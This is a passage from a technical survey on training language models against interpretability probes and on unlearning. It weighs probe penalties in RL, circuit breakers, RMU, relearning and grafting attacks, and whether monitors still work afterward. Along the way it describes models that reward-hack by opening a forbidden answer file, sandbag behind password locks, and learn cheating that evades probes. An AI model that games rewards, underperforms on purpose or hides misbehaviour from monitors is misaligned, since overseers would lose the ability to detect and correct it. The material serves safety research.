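Fel and colleagues also propose penalizing the use of a signal rather than its presence. In the toy network, let r be the trainable readout weight on the first activation, a. A penalty on r² falls only if the output layer stops reading a, so the detector keeps working. The network can also reduce a penalty on (r·a)² by setting a to zero, which disables the detector. Fel and colleagues saw both outcomes in an image classifier. Neither penalty stops the network from producing the old output through b, so the behavior can continue if the task still rewards that output.

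### Changing an answer's score or changing the answers

In reinforcement learning, developers can add a probe in two ways, and the difference comes from the product rule of calculus. Let π(t) be the model's probability of writing a text t, and let s(t) be the probe's score on that text. The average score is the sum of π(t)·s(t) over all texts. Both factors depend on the model's weights, so the gradient of the average has two parts:

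∇E[s] = E[ s(t) · ∇log π(t) ] + E[ ∇s(t) ]

The s(t)·∇log π(t) part changes which texts the model writes. The ∇s(t) part changes the activations, and so the score, of a text that the model has already written. A penalty that only lowers the reward drops the ∇s(t) part, because the algorithm treats each score as a plain number. With a task reward R and a penalty of strength λ, the update follows

E[ (R(t) − λ·s(t)) · ∇log π(t) ]

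Suppose that in the toy network, the chance of a harmful answer on harmful inputs rises with y. Training on the gradient of a² changes a and leaves b alone. The reward-only update depends on a and b only through y, whose derivatives with respect to them are 1 and 0.5, so it changes a twice as much as b. If the penalty is larger than the reward for the harmful answer, both shrink together, and by the time a has fallen to 0.4, b is 0.2 and the output is down to 0.5x. The detector's signal therefore can't disappear while the behavior continues. If the reward is larger than the penalty, both grow, and the detector's signal becomes stronger than before.

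But the toy example has only one kind of harmful answer. A real model can misbehave in many ways, and the probe will give some of them low scores. When one of these also earns a high task reward, R(t) − λ·s(t) is large and the update makes that text more likely. This happens even though the formula contains no derivative of the probe.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. If T is the average of the score s before an update, ω is the factor by which the update multiplies a text's probability, and Δs is the change in the score of an unchanged text, then

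ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

The covariance measures selection, the shift in which texts the model writes. The E[ω·Δs] term, which biologists call transmission, measures how much the scores of the same texts change. Suppose half of a model's answers cheat and score 1, while the other half are honest and score 0, so the average is 0.5. If cheating falls to 40% and the scores don't change, the average drops to 0.4, entirely through selection. If cheating stays at 50% but each cheating answer now scores 0.8, the average also drops to 0.4, entirely through transmission. A developer who looks only at the average can't tell whether the model is cheating less or hiding it better.

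Training can also reinforce traits that nobody chose to reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the finished models followed almost every wrong hint. A model could learn to escape a probe in the same way, if the answers that earn reward for other reasons also tend to escape the probe.

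A reward-only penalty doesn't guarantee zero transmission, because the weights that make one answer more likely also help compute the activations for every other answer. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that models under such penalties first wrote cheating answers that the probe misjudged, and later also changed their representations. Prasad and colleagues prevented such changes from affecting the reward by scoring texts on a frozen copy of the model. Soubki and colleagues used fewer resources for measurement by reading the activations at one layer and training only the layers above it. With either method, a given text always gets the same score.

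The defensive methods, circuit breakers and RMU, differentiate directly through the activations they measure, so none of this favors them. They are protected because nothing in their loss rewards the harmful output. Prasad and colleagues' method passes no gradient through the probes, but a false claim can earn a reward if the probes misjudge it. The most dangerous combination is a gradient through the detector and a reward for the behavior, as in the toy case that ended in perfect concealment.

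### The arithmetic of the acceptable alternative

A LessWrong post from March 2026, *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, makes the best-known argument for reward-only penalties. It accepts Yudkowsky's warning but adds that methods may differ enormously in how much misbehavior they remove relative to the interpretability they destroy, and that some could do a lot of good with little loss of interpretability.

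The post's example has 32 attempts at a task, of which an accurate probe flags 16 as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 went unflagged because they were honest, not because something inside the model made the probe fail, so training reinforces almost entirely honest attempts. Reinforcement learning works on existing variation, and most of the variation in the probe's readings comes from whether the model cheated. Passing a gradient through the probe is different, according to the post, because rotating one direction in activation space is far easier than rebuilding the circuits that produce cheating.

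Suppose 16 answers are bad and the probe catches 95% of bad answers, so it misses 0.8 of them on average. If 16 good answers also succeed, the missed ones make up 0.8/16.8, or about 5%, of what training reinforces. If only one good answer succeeds, they make up 0.8/1.8, or 44%. To bring that share down to 5%, the probe would have to catch about 99.7% of bad answers. Having more good answers that succeed can therefore reduce the share more than a much better probe would.

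These shares can also persist. In an idealized version of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Bad answers that the probe catches become vanishingly rare, but if those it misses get the same reward as good answers, the ratio of missed to good answers never changes. The model ends up misbehaving either 5% or 44% of the time, and the probe detects none of it. If each update raises that ratio by even 1%, it goes from 1 to 20 to 1 to 1 after about 300 updates.

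The post's argument holds at the start of training, but it assumes that the probe's misses stay fixed. If the probe misses one bad answer in twenty at random, no way of writing evades it more often than another, so the model can't learn to evade it. But if it misses every cheat that comes with a reassuring explanation, the model can learn to add one, and the probe soon catches less than 95% of bad answers. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with random errors, which suppressed cheating better than real probes and language-model judges that were at least as accurate before training. How strongly a probe's errors follow a pattern may therefore matter more than how many it makes. The post concedes that its argument probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe.

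Wong and colleagues' coding tasks show how an acceptable alternative changes the payoffs. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5, while a flag from the monitor cost 3. Against a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, a cheat was worth

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

When cheating usually broke out, honest attempts solved about 35% of the problems. One attempt was therefore worth

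0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. Honesty paid better. At a success rate of 20%, where the model began on these problems, an honest attempt would also be worth 0.8, no more than cheating. At 49%, the starting rate on an easier set, it would be worth 1.67.

The easier problems did help. Without any monitor, every run on the hard set ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy one. Easier problems make training less likely to find evasion before it has established honest behavior, but a cheat that never sets off the monitor still earns the full 3.5, the most an honest solution can earn.

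A model with very few honest successes may also fail to learn from them. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzles where the right action was rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action won, and a run had an even chance when that number was about 35. At that rate, an honest solution that wins in one group out of a hundred would need about 3,500 groups to have an even chance of being learned. Rare kinds of evasion presumably need many groups too, but this is reassuring mainly when honest successes are plentiful.

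In the comments on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, its author ranks four designs from worst to best: a gradient through the probe, a penalty on the reward, a penalty computed on a frozen copy, and the separation of beliefs from desires described in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. The product rule supports the order of the first three if the task and probe are the same in each.

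A commenter proposes a more cautious method that keeps the probe out of both the loss and the reward. Developers would watch the probe's readings during training and stop when signs of cheating increase. They would then find the tasks that allowed the cheating, fix them, and restart from a point before it began. No update would favor a cheat for escaping the probe, but the commenter admits that a cheat that happened to escape would still go unnoticed. Fixing the tasks also removes the reward for cheating, whereas a penalty only offsets it.

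## Is the capability gone from defended models?

To check whether a capability remains in a model's weights after training, researchers try to recover it or look for traces of it in the activations. They need these tests because they can't tell from the training objective alone what remains. They have usually found the capability, except with a few recent unlearning methods and in models whose weights never held it.

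### Two tests of circuit breaking

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested circuit breaking on models known to have the capability in question. They used password-locked models, which answer multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt contains a password and wrongly when it doesn't. These stand in for models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on capability tests.

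Their recovery method, reference-grafting, edits the activations while the model runs. Let v be a direction of length 1 that separates the activations computed with the password from those computed without it, and let t* be the average position along v when the password is present. Grafting replaces each activation h with

h − (h · v)v + t*v

This replaces the activation's component along v with the unlocked value. That value is the same for every question, so the edit can't give the model any answers. Le and colleagues measured recovery as the share of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy that an edit closes. On eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, grafting at five layers closed between 94% and 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning did.

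The lock worked like a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the eleven models, locked activations had a value of −28 along v, and unlocked ones had a value of +68. Accuracy stayed low until the grafted value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then jumped. Setting the value to zero moves it only 29% of the way, which explains why deleting the direction recovered only about a third of the gap on average.

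Le and colleagues then added circuit breaking to the lock, so that the model also rerouted the activations it computed without the password. The same graft now recovered −11% of the gap, so accuracy fell slightly below the locked level. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. They also fitted a much richer edit, a linear map from locked activations to unlocked ones. It reproduced the unlocked activations closely, and almost exactly along the direction the lock depends on, but recovered no more than 2% of the gap. Their explanation is that the added weights reroute the activations on every pass through the network, so later layers undo an edit's earlier repairs.

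Le and colleagues describe the capability as "gated, not destroyed," though it looks gone if judged by these attacks alone. With the password, the circuit-broken model still scored within 0.04 of the original model's accuracy. When they switched off the weights that circuit breaking had added, the ordinary lock came back.

The password is better evidence for that conclusion than deleting the circuit breaker. The circuit breaker here is an adapter, a set of small matrices added to weights that don't change, so deleting it restores the earlier model even if it had blocked every trace of the knowledge. The password brought out the capability while the circuit breaker was running.

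The relearning test therefore gave a false negative, missing a capability the model had all along. This result comes from one small model and four training runs. The researchers also wanted the model to keep its capability behind a password, whereas a developer who applies circuit breakers to bomb recipes wants them blocked in every case. The experiment can't show what happens to knowledge that training doesn't protect.

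The result was less clear on a circuit-broken model that other researchers had released. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues scored only the answer letter. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was garbled, and counting only coherent answers reduced the recovery to 35%. Circuit breaking is meant to garble text, which can't be detected by scoring a single letter.

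Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, read the activations instead of trying to repair them. The method borrows from the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. For each multiple-choice question, Dingeto takes the activation at the last token of every candidate answer. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the readout direction is

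w = average of (x_correct − mean of x_wrong)

where x_correct is the activation for the right answer and x_wrong stands for those of the wrong ones. On a new question, the candidate whose activation has the largest dot product with w counts as the one the model recognizes.

The readout found the right answer 93% of the time on a password-locked version of Gemma-2-9b and 90% of the time on a circuit-broken version. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and on questions the models didn't know, the readout was right about 30% of the time. Dingeto also checked that the model uses the direction w. Adding w to the activations of a wrong answer made an ordinary Gemma choose that answer 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

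RMU gave the opposite result. The readout's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 85% before unlearning to 39% afterwards, barely above its 35% on questions the model had never known. When Dingeto applied RMU only to cybersecurity, accuracy on that subject fell to 34%, but it also fell from 91% to 68% on biology and from 76% to 51% on chemistry.

### Why the tests disagree

| | Password lock | Password lock with circuit breaking | RMU |
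|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the answer | 93% right | 90% right | 39% right |
| Fixed edit to the activations | 94–101% of the gap recovered | −11%, or 35% on the released model | No comparable test |
| Retraining | 90–103% of the gap recovered | At most 19% recovered | Most of the knowledge recovered |

These figures come from different models, but the pattern makes sense because each test has different requirements. A readout requires the answer to be present at some layer in a form that a linear probe can use. A fixed edit also requires that the later layers can still turn the repaired activations into an answer. Retraining can change those layers, and succeeds if the weights still hold enough to build on and the attacker trains for long enough in the right way.

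Circuit breaking left the answer readable but stopped the rest of the network from using it. RMU made the answer unreadable but left the weights close enough to the originals for retraining to restore it. The toy network pushed to one fixed vector behaved the same way, because its earlier layers still supplied the signal. Each method passes a test that the other fails, but neither removed the capability by the cost standard.

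Dingeto uses the words differently, calling knowledge concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased if none of them can. Dingeto classes RMU as erasure, without disputing that a little retraining can restore some of what it erased. It's doubtful that RMU meets even this definition, since jailbreaks, which are prompts, still work on it.

A positive readout is strong evidence that a capability remains, but a negative one is only weak evidence that it has gone. Dingeto showed this by training a model to answer correctly only after a trigger, while also training it to hide its knowledge from the readout. The readout fell to the level it shows for questions the model didn't know, yet the model still answered 71% of questions correctly when the trigger was present.

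### Retraining on some facts to recover others

The evidence that retraining undoes RMU goes back to 2024, when Deeb and Roger tried to fix a weakness in relearning tests. If a model answers questions about the unlearned facts correctly after being retrained on them, the retraining may simply have taught it those facts again. Deeb and Roger therefore retrained the model on only some of the unlearned facts and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events.

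In each run, they retrained an unlearned Llama 3 8B on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They tried RMU and two older methods, one that raises the model's loss on the forgotten text and one that trains it on wrong answers. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88% for every method on everything the model had learned in its original training, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

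The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scores 65%, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% then means the attack regained about 80% of the original's lead over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

Two controls make the result more convincing. In one, Deeb and Roger assigned random birthdays to invented names. After retraining on some of these birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them before got at most 31.2% of the held-out ones correct, so the retraining wasn't teaching the answers. In the other, they built a model they knew was hiding facts. They taught it birthdays while holding the later half of its layers fixed, then made it unlearn them while holding the earlier half fixed, so the layers that had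 learned the facts couldn't lose them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35% after unlearning, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model scored only 25% on material it was supposed to keep, and they still recovered the forgotten years. They also attacked a model trained with RepNoise, a defense meant to make retraining harder, and recovered the knowledge after trying many learning rates and training lengths. A similar search might have done better than 19% on the circuit-broken model.

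Facts a model had learned in a short extra round of training were easier to remove. The recovery rate for the invented birthdays was below 35% with both older methods, though it stayed high with RMU. Researchers often test unlearning by teaching a model made-up facts and then removing them. This result suggests that such tests make unlearning look more effective than it is.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method might pass the test without removing anything if it hid each fact in a different part of the network. They also acknowledge that the test works only for separate facts, not for a skill such as programming, where practice on one part helps with the rest.

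### What unlearning changes inside the network

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, offer an explanation for why knowledge returns so easily. They estimate how much a neuron contributes to an answer with the formula

A = h · ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability the model gives to the answer. A positive A means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative A means that it works against it.

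Unlearning can lower P by weakening the support or by adding opposition. Suppose one neuron contributes +5 to a fact. Erasing the fact would reduce that contribution to zero, but a new contribution of −5 from another neuron would also bring the total to zero. If later training halves the opposing neuron's effect, the total rises to +2.5, half of the original support. Yang and colleagues found that most of the methods they examined, including RMU, increased opposition more than they reduced support. The opposing neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention mechanism that determine which earlier words a token draws on.

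They also ran relearning tests on two models with 3 billion weights, using facts about celebrities. After RMU, retraining Llama-3.2 on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised its accuracy on the others from 0% to 53%, and retraining on three tenths raised it to 76%. The 0% starting point exaggerates the recovery, because the researchers tested only on questions that the unlearned model had got wrong. Each question had three options, so a model that then started guessing at random would score 33%. Both RMU scores are well above that. But when the researchers retrained Llama on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the forgotten facts, no method's score rose above 33%, so that part of the experiment doesn't show that any knowledge returned.

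Yang and colleagues looked at which neurons change, while Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at directions in activation space. They ranked the directions by how much activations vary along them when Llama-3.1-8B reads the text to be forgotten. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed activations along the dominant directions. Relearning reversed those changes first, often by more than 90%, and left the changes along minor directions largely in place.

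With a simplified model of training, they derived that the share of a change that relearning reverses is about

1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If an attack is long enough to reverse 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The likely reason is that dominant directions carry what many texts have in common, so retraining on almost any related text restores them.

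Both accounts imply that a model's answers are a poor guide to what unlearning has done inside it, and Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. They take a question about a concept such as Harry Potter, replace the names with anonymous ones, and subtract one version's activations from the other's, which should leave a difference that reflects the concept itself. These differences point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the concept and scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models they tested, the differences were more scattered for authors that other researchers had invented than for Harry Potter.

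They then made three of the models unlearn well-known subjects. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the text badly. It brought Llama-3-8B's score on the forgotten material to zero but left the pattern of differences almost unchanged. RMU disturbed the pattern more but didn't erase it.

The correlation between scatter and how easily an attacker can recover the knowledge changes sign with the attack. More scatter went with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51). It went with more recovery when the attacker steered the activations (+0.48) or searched for an adversarial suffix to the prompt (+0.45), though these two correlations used other measures of scatter. Gradient ascent was the only method that consistently reduced the steering attack to near chance, even though it had barely changed the geometry in Llama-3. Peleg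 and colleagues propose the scatter as a quick check before running attacks. It can indicate that a subject is still in the model, but a developer who wants to know which attacks will work still has to try them.

### Methods that come closer to removal

Yang and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a method called SSIUU. It adds a term to an ordinary unlearning loss that holds the opposing influences near their previous level, so that training can lower the loss only by weakening the support. When Llama was retrained on a tenth of the forgotten celebrity facts after SSIUU, its accuracy was 15%, well below chance. On questions about invented authors, where the score measures overlap with the wording of the true answer, retraining raised the score from 18 to 32 after SSIUU and from 14 to 88 after RMU. The original model scored 90.

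SSIUU breaks Mowshowitz's rule because the attribution formula is an interpretability tool and its output is used directly in the loss. Yang and colleagues report that the finished model has few opposing neurons, but they trained it to have few by that same measure, so the result isn't independent evidence of removal. The relearning test is much better evidence because it wasn't used in training.

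Xiao and colleagues' method deletes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which shifts the changes to the minor ones. They added it to several existing methods, including MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking trains part of each layer to produce outputs at right angles to the old ones, much as circuit breakers do. CIR removes dominant directions from the gradient. The results below are for cybersecurity questions on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 57.6% on them before unlearning and 65.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

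| | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and the new method | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

On its own, an objective very similar to that of circuit breakers did no better here than RMU, and the model regained nearly all its knowledge after retraining. With both additions, the model regained only about a fifth of its original lead over guessing and kept its general ability. The new method's effect depends on what it is combined with, since adding it to RMU alone lowered the score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

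The same combination resisted retraining on biology, where accuracy reached only 26.4%, compared with 64.0% originally. By Xiao and colleagues' formula, however, a longer attack would recover more. A direction with a hundredth of the variance can still be restored, but it takes a hundred times as many steps. Their main comparison also lacks a model that never learned the material, so it can't show how the amount of training needed to relearn it compares with the amount needed to learn it for the first time.

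Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, did make that comparison. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle did. They found the same result in an arithmetic experiment, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

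They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the oracle. It produced the same outputs as the bilingual copy but learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The two copies differed only in their starting weights, so the knowledge of Korean that the bilingual copy regained so quickly must have been left over in its old weights.

This suggested a practical method. Developers rarely have an oracle, but they can suppress a capability with ordinary unlearning and then train a fresh network on the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh network learns from what the suppressed model does and has no access to capabilities that remain hidden in it. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. In every case the new network relearned the capability more slowly than the suppressed model, and in some cases it came close to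 a network trained on filtered data. RMU did worst in arithmetic, apparently because it had done more damage to addition and subtraction before distillation.

Training a whole new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

Here θ_suppressed is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets how much noise to add. With α at 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its old value. The damaged network then learns from the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers its useful abilities. Discarding more of the old weights made the suppressed capability slower to relearn, but it also made the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the result was as hard to retrain as a model that had never seen the data, and producing it took 60% to 80% of the computation needed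 to train such a model.

The results were less impressive on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied the method to hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, with α at 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. Relearning became slower in all their tests, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between slower relearning and lower MMLU scores. They attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data.

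The most important point for the dispute about training on internals is that the models resisted relearning only after the researchers replaced the old weights. This was true both of RMU, which works on activations, and of another unlearning method, which uses only outputs and worked better in arithmetic. Neither kind of signal was enough to remove the capability by itself, and distillation improved the results of both methods.

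A developer can also keep the dangerous material out of training. Lee and colleagues and Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to check all of a large model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) takes the opposite view and presents filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into models with public weights. Filtering requires developers to know before training which knowledge they want to exclude. It would be little use against dishonesty, because a model can learn about lying from almost any novel or court report.

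### When suppression is enough

Defenders of circuit breakers can reply that a developer doesn't have to erase a nerve-agent recipe from a chatbot to keep a stranger from getting it. The stranger can only type prompts, so the defense only has to withstand prompts. Deeb and Roger accept this in principle, describing removal as a stronger property than safety strictly requires and allowing that a model could resist jailbreaks with the information still in its weights. The experiments by Le and colleagues also support the reply, since their circuit breaker withstood attackers who could edit activations and retrain the model, which is far more than a user can do.

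Shankar and colleagues judge whether a defense is sufficient by what access the attacker has. A publisher who wants to show that a chatbot reproduces its articles only needs to query the chatbot, so suppressing the text is usually enough. They think hazardous knowledge must actually be removed from the model, because a determined attacker may obtain the weights. None of the methods they survey reliably removes it, but a company that can keep its weights secret does not need to meet that standard.

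The reply should therefore satisfy a company that runs the model on its own servers, protects the weights from theft and doesn't let customers retrain it. But the company still has to know that the suppression holds against prompts, which is hard to establish. Deeb and Roger note that researchers have tended to overestimate resistance to jailbreaks, because nobody can try them all. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the circuit breaker defeated every attack on the weights and activations that they tried on their own model, but the password, a few characters in the prompt, still bypassed it completely.

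Ordinary prompts can sometimes recover forgotten answers too. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how much each word in a question contributed to a model's answer. After unlearning, the models tended to lose focus on the words that had mattered most, which fits with where Yang and colleagues found the opposing neurons. Adding a short instruction to focus on those words, without changing the weights, recovered an average of 51% of the forgotten answers about news articles and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books.

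RMU resisted this attack better than most of the six methods. The attack recovered only 9.5% of the news answers and 14.3% of the book answers. Zhang and colleagues also took the important words from the model as it was before unlearning, and an outside attacker might not have access to that version. But an attacker could guess many of the words from the question, and a company that relies on suppression would have to expect attackers to try.

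A company that sells fine-tuning is in a weaker position, even if it keeps the weights private. Customers could retrain the model on a few dangerous facts and recover others, as Deeb and Roger did. Some might undo the unlearning by accident. When Yang and colleagues used gradient ascent on Qwen-2.5 and then retrained it on 1,000 harmless instructions, it answered 64% of the forgotten questions correctly, about twice what guessing would give. Most other methods withstood the same retraining much better. The company could screen customers' training data for hazardous material, but that wouldn't catch harmless instructions like these.

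The reply doesn't help developers who release a model's weights. An attacker who has downloaded them can try as many learning rates as they like, and the developer can't withdraw or patch the model. Sheshadri and colleagues needed only two examples to undo most of the unlearning in their models. For an open release, a developer would need to filter the training data or rebuild the weights, and Lee and colleagues achieved their closest match in the language experiment with a network of only 100 million weights.

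## Do monitors still work after such training?

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can tolerate suppressed knowledge, but it needs monitors it can trust. Critics of training on internals expect the training to ruin the probe it uses, and perhaps similar probes. At worst, even a new probe trained afterward would find nothing. In experiments so far, the probe used in training has often failed and related monitors have sometimes failed with it, but new linear probes have nearly always worked.

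Most of these experiments aimed to improve a model's behavior, not to defeat probes. A model can learn to evade a fixed activation monitor if training specifically rewards it for doing so, so the good results below depend on training that doesn't reward evasion this directly.

### A precedent from text classifiers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, wanted to stop classifiers of tweets from using the writer's race, gender or age. A small network turned each tweet into a vector, and one classifier used that vector to predict something harmless, such as whether the tweet was cheerful. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the writer's race from the same vector, and the network was trained to make the adversary fail. They ran the same experiment for gender and age.

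The adversary's accuracy ended up close to 50%, about the same as guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. It recovered race 56.0% of the time in one task and 63.1% in another, compared with 64.5% and 71.5% when the network was trained without an adversary. It recovered gender 58.5% of the time, compared with 60.1%, and age 57.3% of the time, compared with 59.4%. Adversarial training had removed between a sixth and three-fifths of the classifier's lead over guessing, although the adversary's score suggested that almost nothing was left.

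Bigger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once each helped in some tasks, but none removed the signal completely. Restarting the adversary at intervals brought no further improvement. The later classifier probably found signal that the adversary missed because it could learn from a finished network, while the adversary had to keep adjusting to one that was still changing.

Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted." A fresh classifier could still find information that the adversary had missed. They wanted to remove that information, so this was a failure for them, but it is partly good news for an auditor trying to detect it.

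### Probes also decay without any pressure

A probe can get worse after training that doesn't involve it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe as a model underwent reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each stage reduced the drop, but the score still fell to 0.792.

Probes do not always decay, though. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful prompts from four base models still worked when applied unchanged to models derived from them. A drop in a probe's accuracy therefore counts against a probe penalty only if similar training without the penalty lowers it less.

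### Training through a probe

Wehner and Fritz used AUC to measure how well probes still detected toxicity after each of their two kinds of training. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic answer above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

When the training loss included a penalty from the probe, the model partly evaded the probe. Training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic answers from 22% to 38%. With the penalty added, the share rose to 35%, a difference of three answers out of the hundred tested. The original probe's AUC was 0.942 after training with the penalty and 0.974 after training without it. Newly trained probes reached 0.973, so toxicity was still easy to read from the model's internals.

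AUC can understate the practical damage. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered the scores of toxic and clean answers together and mostly kept their order. Suppose toxic answers used to score 0.9 and clean ones 0.4, and now they score 0.45 and 0.1. The AUC hasn't changed, but a monitor that fires at 0.5 no longer catches anything. Developers can fix this by lowering the threshold if they have labeled examples and know to check.

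When Wehner and Fritz instead used probes only to choose which answers the model should prefer, toxicity stayed highly detectable. It was the comparison method, which chose answers with an ordinary text classifier, that did the most damage:

| What chose the preferred answers | Toxic answers | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
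| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

They suggest that a model learning preferences from probe scores has to keep the features that separate good answers from bad ones. That is possible, but they ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy. In a similar comparison by Fel and colleagues, preference training on a text judge's scores barely affected an existing harm probe. The safest reading is that keeping internals out of training doesn't guarantee that probes will still work afterward.

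Fel and colleagues also tested whether it matters how the probe's score enters training. In one experiment, a model solved arithmetic puzzles while it had access to a forbidden file containing the answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time within ten updates. Penalties based on internal scores almost eliminated this, whether or not a gradient passed through the score, and the model learned to solve 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. In another experiment, they took two models that readily answered harmful requests and trained them to stop.

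| | Before training | Old probe after a gradient passed through it | Old probe after use as a reward | Fresh probe after a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the file (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful text (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

So the gradient largely ruined the old probe even though the behavior had improved. To isolate the cause, Fel and colleagues added a gradient through the trained model's activations to a version of the harm training that lacked one. The old probe's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 in the other. The harm experiments used one run per setting, and Goodfire, which ran them, has a commercial interest in training on internals. Still, this controlled comparison is better evidence than a comparison between papers.

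Longer training through the probe made it less accurate. After 400 updates, its AUC in one model was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Newly trained linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. A small neural-network probe did only slightly better, as it did in a model trained with no harm penalty, so there was little sign that the information had moved into a form that linear probes can't read.

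### Refitting the probe during training

Nanda worried that refitting a probe throughout training would make a property unreadable. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) tested this on harmfulness and dishonesty. The gradient passed through the probes, which provided the only signal for good behavior.

Training against frozen probes failed. The harm penalty fell to zero, but the models' answers still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale, compared with about 0.7 for the untrained models. When the researchers updated the probes after every step, harmfulness fell much further. On a test that pressures a model to contradict its stated beliefs, honesty rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe and to 75% with a set of them.

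New linear probes fitted to the trained models detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Nanda was right that refitting would make the technique more effective, but the loss of readability he feared did not happen in these models. It did happen in the small network that Fel and colleagues studied. However, the task rewarded that network for using the signal, whereas Libon and colleagues gave their models no reward for harmful or dishonest answers.

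However, the trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they changed the subject, gave useless instructions or produced broken text. One answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish."

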